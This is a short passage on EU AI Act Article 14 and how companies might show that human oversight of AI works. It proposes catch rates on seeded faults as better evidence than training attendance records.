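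Article 14 covers much of what a supervisor needs, but it doesn't set a catch rate or mention testing the overseers. The Volvo crashes also suggest that awareness of over-reliance is a weak safeguard by itself. Technical standards may eventually define effective oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Until the rest are finished, a company has to decide how to show that its oversight works. Catch rates on seeded faults that the machine misses would be better evidence than training attendance records.
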